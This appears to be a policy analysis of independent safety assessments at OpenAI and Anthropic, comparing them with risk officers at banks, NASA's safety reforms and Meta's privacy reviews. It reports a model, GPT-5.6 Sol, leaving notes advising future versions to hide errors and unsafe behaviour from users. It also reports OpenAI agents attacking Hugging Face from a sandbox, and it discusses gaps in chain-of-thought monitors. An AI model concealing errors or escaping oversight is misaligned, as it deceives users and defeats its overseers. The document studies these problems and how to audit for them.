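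| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying what happens inside the model | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records, for that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

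Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has some reason to worry, because GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's team can question partly trained versions of a model and see which behaviour earned rewards. If the team finds a task that rewards concealment, engineers can fix it before the next run.

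Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee outside this group approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, NPR reports.

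Another rule limits what Apollo may publish from these conversations. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It needs either an *attestation*, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, or its own evidence, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against mistakes and rumours. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and may be able to work out who said it if few people knew about the monitor.

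OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings. Readers could still be told that OpenAI's monitors are reliable and have no way to check.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. thezvi makes the same comparison and adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could reduce risk more than an audit would, because its findings go straight to people who can change a training run. But outsiders may learn less about OpenAI's safety from it than from an audit.

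METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI intends this test to be broader, but they have not settled its scope.

Transluce's work may eventually reveal the most about the standing of OpenAI's safety staff. The two organizations hope to follow Transluce's first assessment with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including a review of how test results inform decisions to release a model. Assessors could then see whether a bad result delayed a launch or was only noted in the system card.

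### Employee-level access

On 12 September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November assessments had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might see staff disagree about a risk. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, and an assessor is unlikely to request a document nobody has mentioned. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team.

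OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims. The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start small, but Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier.

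According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

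METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because Anthropic chose METR, and a bank can't choose its inspector.

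Even when assessors have wide access, others may not be able to check their report. From August to October, in a separate project, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason deserves weight, because a report that helps competitors speed up could add to the danger it describes.

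METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public could not have discovered this alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has promised to publish its own view of where it stands under the policy. METR accepts no payment for this work, though it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

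The biggest difference between the two companies may be what their outside assessments cover. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, but thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. They mostly cover how models behave and whether tests and monitors work, which is closer to risk reduction than checking records would be. But they wouldn't show whether executives had ignored a veto on a training run or restarted a run without the required review. Safety staff may need an outside compliance check to protect their formal powers.

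### Three dismissals

Working with outsiders can also be risky for safety staff. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that on 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Tomek Korbak worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on alignment. The company accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was or who received it.

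Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and that the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.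 All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also repeated the commitment to embed outside assessors.

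Neither account can be confirmed from public information. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious breach that it can't describe without repeating the leak or exposing private employment matters. It is equally possible that the researchers did what they thought their jobs required. A written record of what Korbak was allowed to share with METR would help settle his case.

Whoever is right, other safety staff have reason to be more careful with outsiders. An assessment may need an employee to explain a weak monitor, but colleagues could later call that explanation a leak. Written permission listing the subjects and documents she may discuss would make her safer. OpenAI's list of approved employees could provide some of this protection, though it also discourages everyone else from speaking. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements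 in access, and that nobody could explain to him why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

Safety employees who talk to outside assessors may not be legally protected. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, but a nonprofit evaluator is none of these. Without clearer protection, the employees who know most might tell an assessor little, even one with an office at OpenAI.

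### What the laws check

OpenAI and Anthropic let assessors in voluntarily, and a less willing company could refuse. Laws can make some checks compulsory, but most of the checks legislators have adopted or proposed would be less thorough than those METR can do at Anthropic.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, requires a developer to assign responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors severe risks (Commitment 8, described in Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The board, or an equivalent body, must receive the results. The company can decide who makes the assessment, so it could choose a weak unit. The Code also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't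 say what this means in practice, and propose a common way to describe levels of access. Without one, a company could claim that two days with a finished model is appropriate access.

New York's RAISE Act focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the state can fine those that make false statements or fail to report. These rules mainly check compliance. The incident reports come closer to measuring risk because they record failures, but fewer reports could mean either that staff prevented more incidents or that they stopped looking for them.

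Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is best suited to checking what is documented, such as whether a developer followed its published framework. If auditors don't have to judge the framework too, a developer could pass every year with a weak one. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so there would be roughly three releases between audits.

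What an audit covered would depend on which document the auditor used. The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses both the EU AI Act and California's law, cover models the company has released and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model get around oversight. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had followed that document might never examine an unreleased prototype that was still being tested, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

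California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The certifier would judge the adequacy of a developer's precautions as well as its compliance. A safety team could gain a lot of influence if the company's legal protection depended on the team's work. But developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The defence could also give executives less reason to be careful, by weakening the threat of lawsuits.

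AB 1405, from the same year, would have the state register AI auditors and take complaints about their conduct. This could make audits of a company's compliance, the adequacy of its policy or its level of risk more trustworthy, because an auditor with a public record of complaints would find it harder to sell easy approvals. The bill doesn't directly check any of these things itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its promise under the accord to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. Such assessments can examine whether the controls are adequate, and an assessor who attacks the controls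 can learn something about risk. But a company can decide which controls the assessor sees, and nobody can enforce the accord if the company chooses badly.

None of these measures seems designed mainly to find out whether risk has fallen. Amodei's proposals, which would let an agency block dangerous training, would require officials who can judge how likely a model is to cause harm. Until regulators have such people, audits will tend to rely on companies' records. Critics have found the same weakness in privacy audits at Meta.

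### Auditors who report to the board

A company could also employ its own auditors. Internal auditors are standard in listed companies and banks, where they check whether the organisation's controls work and report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt internal audit. A chief audit executive would draft a plan based on the company's largest risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would in principle have unrestricted access to internal information.

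Outside assessors could work at three levels. For the model, they would check whether tests reveal its real abilities and whether filters stop harmful output. For the surrounding systems, they would examine access controls, monitoring, the security of the model's weights and incident response. For governance, they would ask who can approve a release, how staff raise objections and who can override a safeguard.

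Before the attack on Hugging Face, an audit of OpenAI's systems could have found that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover hacking evaluations, and an audit of its governance could have found that nobody had made clear who could keep a suspended test from restarting. Either finding would have been useful in June if managers had acted on it.

Gomez and colleagues admit that the most direct audits, those of the models themselves, are the hardest to do. They require scarce experts and can delay a release, and their findings go out of date quickly as models and attacks change. They may not be feasible at all for unreleased models that change quickly. Governance audits are cheaper, cause less delay and stay valid for longer. A company under pressure may therefore prefer them, although it could pass one while a model is escaping from its sandbox. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining audits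 at different levels, which costs the most but makes it easier to notice when a committee's view of a risk differs from the technical evidence.

There is also a trade-off between access and independence. Auditors need code, logs and interviews to reach reliable conclusions, but each person given access could leak information. Employees pose less of a security risk than outsiders but may find it harder to be independent. Gomez and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Frequent audits keep the findings current but take up the time of the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

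At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee would benefit most, because an internal auditor would give it information that doesn't come from the executives it oversees. Gomez and colleagues cite work by Jonas Schuett, who doubted that auditors could stay truly independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An auditor can tell the board that a chief executive overrode a safeguard, but the board still has to be willing to confront him.

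## Evidence from banks, NASA and corporate privacy offices

OpenAI and Anthropic have had too few pauses and reorganisations for anyone to separate the effect of a strong safety function from the effects of other changes in the same months. Banks have employed risk officers for much longer, and there are enough banks to compare statistically. The samples from NASA and the privacy offices of large companies are small, but investigators and researchers have studied closely how staff there gained or lost influence.

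### Banks with stronger risk functions

A bank's risk staff estimate how much it could lose and try to keep traders and executives from taking dangerous positions. Such positions can earn money for years before they fail, so people whose bonuses depend on this year's profit have a reason to take them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) examines whether banks with stronger risk functions took less risk.

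The researchers examined 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used annual filings to build an index of the strength of each company's risk function. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. A statistical method set the weights, so the researchers did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

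Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, its tail risk was 13.2% lower the following year, which would reduce the 4.7% fall to about 4.1%. Comparing different banks gave a smaller reduction, of 5.4%.

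The index also predicted how banks fared in the financial crisis. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better profits. However, the index did not clearly predict a bank's holdings of risky mortgage securities once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for how steeply those holdings grew with bank size. A strong risk function may have helped banks more with their ordinary lending than with the assets that set off the crisis.

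A cautious bank might choose both safer loans and a stronger risk officer, so the officer might not be the cause of the lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for a permanently cautious culture, but not for a bank becoming more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore estimated each bank's index partly from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower risk remained. They conclude that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole effect, though they think these changes also matter.

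Suffering in a crisis did not seem to lead banks to build stronger risk functions. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. Investors gave banks little encouragement to do so, since a stronger risk function brought higher share returns only in the crisis years.

### When the risk officer favours risk

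Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the American Sociological Review in 2017. They studied how the 157 largest American banks used *derivatives* from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or whether a borrower pays. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives. These banks were not more likely to use older and safer kinds, so they probably weren't just expanding all their trading.

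JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold. We can't tell from this example how much difference the officer made, because the whole market for credit derivatives was growing quickly and JP Morgan bought another large bank in 2004. The comparison across 157 banks is better evidence, but the amount of derivatives a bank holds doesn't measure how much it will lose, and a bank can use some derivatives to protect itself.

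Pernell has suggested two reasons why a risk officer might increase risk. The first is that risk managers lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few banks were in danger of failing, and regained it by promising higher profits. In her account, reported by Newswise, they came to see a margin of safety as money that wasn't earning returns for shareholders, and used derivatives to raise the bank's risk to the permitted limit. The second is that other managers may have become less careful because risk now seemed to be someone else's job. These explanations are less certain than the main result because the study measured banks' holdings and had no data on managers' thinking.

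New laws also put pressure on companies to manage risk better, among them the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at Enron. Pernell says that bank chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying. The new officers had real power, but they used it for a purpose the legislators had not intended.

### Rank, independence and the reason for the appointment

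The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a more direct test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

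| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Lower tail risk where the function was stronger |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | More of the riskiest derivatives where there was an officer |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Banks that the law forced to add a committee or officer, and other banks | No reduction in risk from either |

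The Dodd-Frank study has limits too. Banks had until 2015 to comply and the data end that year, so the latest appointees had hardly started work. The researchers could check how often a committee met but couldn't tell from public filings whether its members understood risk management. They found that risk fell after the law passed, but they could not attribute the fall to the committees or officers. Other parts of the law, such as its stress tests, may have helped.

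Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit or compliance officer as a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole bank. By that definition, every bank in their sample had one by 2008, compared with only about 27% of the banks in Pernell's sample. Ellul and Yerramilli were therefore mostly measuring the strength of a bank's risk function, while Pernell and her colleagues were measuring whether a bank had created a particular post.

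Rank alone can't explain the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measures the risk officer's rank and pay, and banks with higher scores had lower risk, but the officers in Pernell's study had also risen to high rank. Rank seems to give risk officers more influence over a bank without determining how they use it.

The evidence for independence is a little better. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the parts of their index, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better oversight by the board, while the chief risk officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. But over the longer period, neither part on its own predicted changes in a bank's tail risk. Having a board committee also doesn't guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion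 on a failed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes.

The explanation that best fits these results is that a risk officer's effect depends on why the bank made the appointment. Banks that built up a risk function over time tended to become safer, while those that added one because of a law did not. The chief executives in Pernell's account wanted to satisfy regulators without giving up profits, and they appointed people who promised both. Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers but had much less trouble with derivatives, and Pernell wonders whether their officers had a different agenda or their superiors kept them under better control. None of these studies directly measured what officers were told to do, so this explanation needs a better test.

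AI companies could have the same problem with a head of safety. If executives value her for getting models released, she may start to look for the fewest safeguards that satisfy the limits in the safety framework. Researchers may also report fewer problems once they believe a safety team is looking for them. A company could check for this by comparing how many faults research teams reported in their own work before and after it appointed her.

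The encouraging results are harder to apply to AI companies. A bank's share price gives a daily measure of how investors see its risk, and a risk officer who prevents a large loss protects the bank's own money. Most of the damage from an escaped AI model could fall on people outside the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives would then have less reason to want a strong safety team, and they would have no daily price to help them judge whether it was working.

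### NASA's dependent safety offices

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam insulation had come off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel, concluded in August 2003 that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

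The shuttle programme had to keep flights on schedule and within budget, and it also paid for most of the safety work on them. The Board found that this made it hard for safety staff to advise independently. Safety staff also depended on the programme for information, because they could do little detailed analysis of their own. Records of earlier problems were spread across several databases that were hard to combine.

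NASA had tried to fix this after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up an office at its headquarters under a senior official, but by 2003 the office was responsible only for policy and advice. It did not run the safety work itself and had little control over the shuttle.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers who had seen the foam strike on film tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain any. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the damage but, in the Board's view, accepted the analysis instead of questioning it. The engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally asked for proof that it was safe. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as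 a maintenance problem. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case similarly trusted the aircraft's 30 years of flying.

The Board recommended an independent *technical engineering authority* that would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse hazards across the whole system, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted headquarters to control and fund the shuttle's safety organisation.

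One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE relies heavily on compliance. Staff must have objective evidence that each critical part and repair meets the requirements, and people outside the project check it. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. Compliance can therefore reduce risk a great deal when engineers know which faults can sink a submarine and can write rules that prevent them.

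NASA's system differed from the one the Board had described. NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved most of this authority to engineering managers at its space centres. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and for the health of crews. Programmes don't control the authorities' funding, and the authorities can take a disagreement up to the administrator. NASA also opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 with specialists who could run their own tests and analyses.

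The new arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, declined to support launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not try to block the flight any further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

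O'Connor and Scolese could not stop the launch, but NASA had recorded their objections and the administrator had to take responsibility for rejecting them. In 2003, engineers' worries had not even led NASA to obtain a photograph. A safety function can therefore gain standing without a final veto, as long as its objections reach the decision-maker and everyone can see who overruled them.

It is harder to say how much the reforms reduced risk. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. Engineers also redesigned parts of the tank and gave crews ways to inspect the wings, which probably protected crews more than the changes in reporting lines did. The reforms may have helped bring about this engineering work, but the flight record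 can't show whether they did.

OpenAI's safety function resembles NASA's before 2003 in several ways. Its teams report to research leaders, who also allocate their computing power. An AI company could copy the Board's remedy by giving safety teams a budget of chips that research managers can't reduce and sole authority to approve exceptions to monitoring and isolation rules. The teams could also decide what counts as an anomaly. Someone with that duty, and no stake in finishing the evaluation, might have questioned the on-call staff's advice in June 2026 to let OpenAI's hacking test continue.

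NASA's technical authority also had advantages that an AI company can't easily copy. The shuttle had a stable design with thousands of written requirements, so the authority could cite the specific requirement a manager wanted to waive. AI developers have far fewer tested standards, and their models change while staff are examining them. An independent safety team with funding but no agreed requirements would have to rely on its own judgement, which might make its objections harder to defend. It would also lose some of the early knowledge that OpenAI hoped to gain by putting safety staff inside research, unless it kept engineers working alongside the people who train the models.

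### Two accounts of privacy officers

Privacy officers at companies that handle personal data are in a similar position to AI safety staff. They work beside engineers who want to release a product, and they try to prevent harm to people outside the company. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied how much influence privacy officers have in the United States and four European countries. They published their first American findings in 2011 and a book, *Privacy on the Ground*, in 2015.

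Privacy officers were most influential in the United States and Germany, although the two countries have very different laws. The United States had no general privacy law, but its main regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and state laws required companies to tell customers when their data had leaked. Executives could not be sure what the FTC would object to next, so they needed someone who could judge what customers and regulators would accept. In Germany, many companies had to appoint a data protection officer, and the law protected that officer's independence. Officers in both countries could take part in decisions about new products, whereas those in Spain and France spent more time on registrations and other formal duties.

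This supports the argument that a legal duty can strengthen a weak team. It also suggests that a broad duty, backed by a regulator who may punish the company, does this better than a detailed list of required forms, because executives need the officer's help to meet the broad duty, while the list only gives her paperwork.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, was less impressed. He interviewed engineers, designers, lawyers and privacy specialists, and described his findings in a series of articles and in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Many engineers told him they rarely dealt with the privacy team. Some thought privacy meant encryption, or giving users a notice to read, and left everything else to the lawyers. Complying with privacy law often consisted of filling in assessments, keeping records and completing training, while the products went on collecting as much data as before. Waldman built on Lauren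 Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance and argued that companies were shaping what the law meant by deciding what to put on the forms.

The two accounts differ partly because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They probably have more influence than most of their peers, and may overestimate how far it reaches. Waldman went further down the organisation and found gaps there, but he couldn't show how common they were across the industry either. Both accounts can be true of the same company, because a chief privacy officer can have the chief executive's attention even if some of the engineers have never heard of her.

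Both findings could apply to an AI developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on similarly broad laws. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, the uncertainty the lawsuit creates could raise the standing of OpenAI's safety staff more than a duty to review a report every six months would. Waldman's interviews suggest checking this with the engineers who build training environments, because they would know whether they have ever changed one because of a safety colleague, and the head of safety might not.

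### Meta's privacy reviews

Facebook, now Meta, came under an FTC privacy order in 2012 that required regular outside assessments. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers carried them out, and its assessment for the two years to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of its users.

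In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a much stricter order, which a court approved the following year. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product, service or practice before introducing it, and document the decision. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must certify each quarter that the company is following the order, and a false certification can bring criminal penalties. An independent board committee approves the compliance officers' appointment, and only the committee can remove them. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say.

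Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change Facebook's incentives, because the company would still earn its money by collecting data and using it to sell advertising. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the settlement added a measured duty without changing the reward for the competing work.

The order did greatly expand privacy work at the company. By early 2025 Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme and increased the staff working mainly on privacy from a few hundred to more than 3,000. Its staff reviewed more than a thousand products and features a month. Product teams generally had to wait for reviewers to approve a change, which gave privacy staff a power that few AI safety teams have had.

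It remained unclear whether more staff and more reviews had made users safer. In 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme fully complied with the order. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

NPR, citing internal documents, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. Human reviewers would no longer examine most projects unless the product team asked or the system identified something unusual. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive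 areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complicated questions, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This defence is reasonable, because if staff have to review a thousand changes a month, many of them trivial, they may have little time for the few that could do serious harm. Automation could also apply a simple rule more consistently than a tired reviewer.

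Whether automation reduces risk depends on how well the system sorts the projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 changes are seriously harmful, and that overworked reviewers who examine all of them catch 12. Meta then automates 900 of the reviews, which gives its staff time to catch nine out of ten of the harmful changes that still reach them. They will catch about 16 if the questionnaire sends them 18 of the 20, but only 9 if it sends them 10. A compliance record would show 1,000 completed reviews in every case.

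The people who answer the questionnaire also want to launch the product. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Krieger left well before the new system began, so he was describing a danger he had seen before, not the system's results.

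In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and presented the cuts as a sign that its programme had matured. Business Insider reported a memo in which Michel Protti, who led privacy and compliance, told staff that the company had made enough progress with automated controls to need fewer people in some roles. The reviewers had made their work routine enough for software to do much of it, which made them easier to replace, as Hickson and colleagues' theory would predict. The remaining staff may have more interesting work, but fewer people are left to notice the software's mistakes.

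A lawsuit from September 2025 also raises doubt about what the reviews achieved. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper oversight and that the company had punished him for warning about it. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. If he is right about the access, Meta carried out thousands of reviews of new features while an older weakness remained open, because a review that begins with a product change can easily miss a problem in a system that nobody is changing.

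AI developers already depend on similar sorting. OpenAI's monitors, for example, select which of its agents' actions a person will review. The company could test the monitors by having people examine a random sample of the actions they passed, and by planting dangerous actions for them to catch. Meta's audits could test its questionnaires in the same way. Without such checks, a company might cut its safety staff because its monitors raise few alarms, even though they are missing dangerous behaviour.

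The 2019 order also allowed only an independent committee of Meta's board to dismiss compliance officers, a protection that AI safety staff lack. If OpenAI's head of safety had the same protection, she could reject a training run with less fear of losing her job. But the order didn't prevent Meta from cutting its compliance officers' staff or changing what a review involved, so an AI company would also need to protect the safety team's budget and its right to examine a model before anyone uses it.
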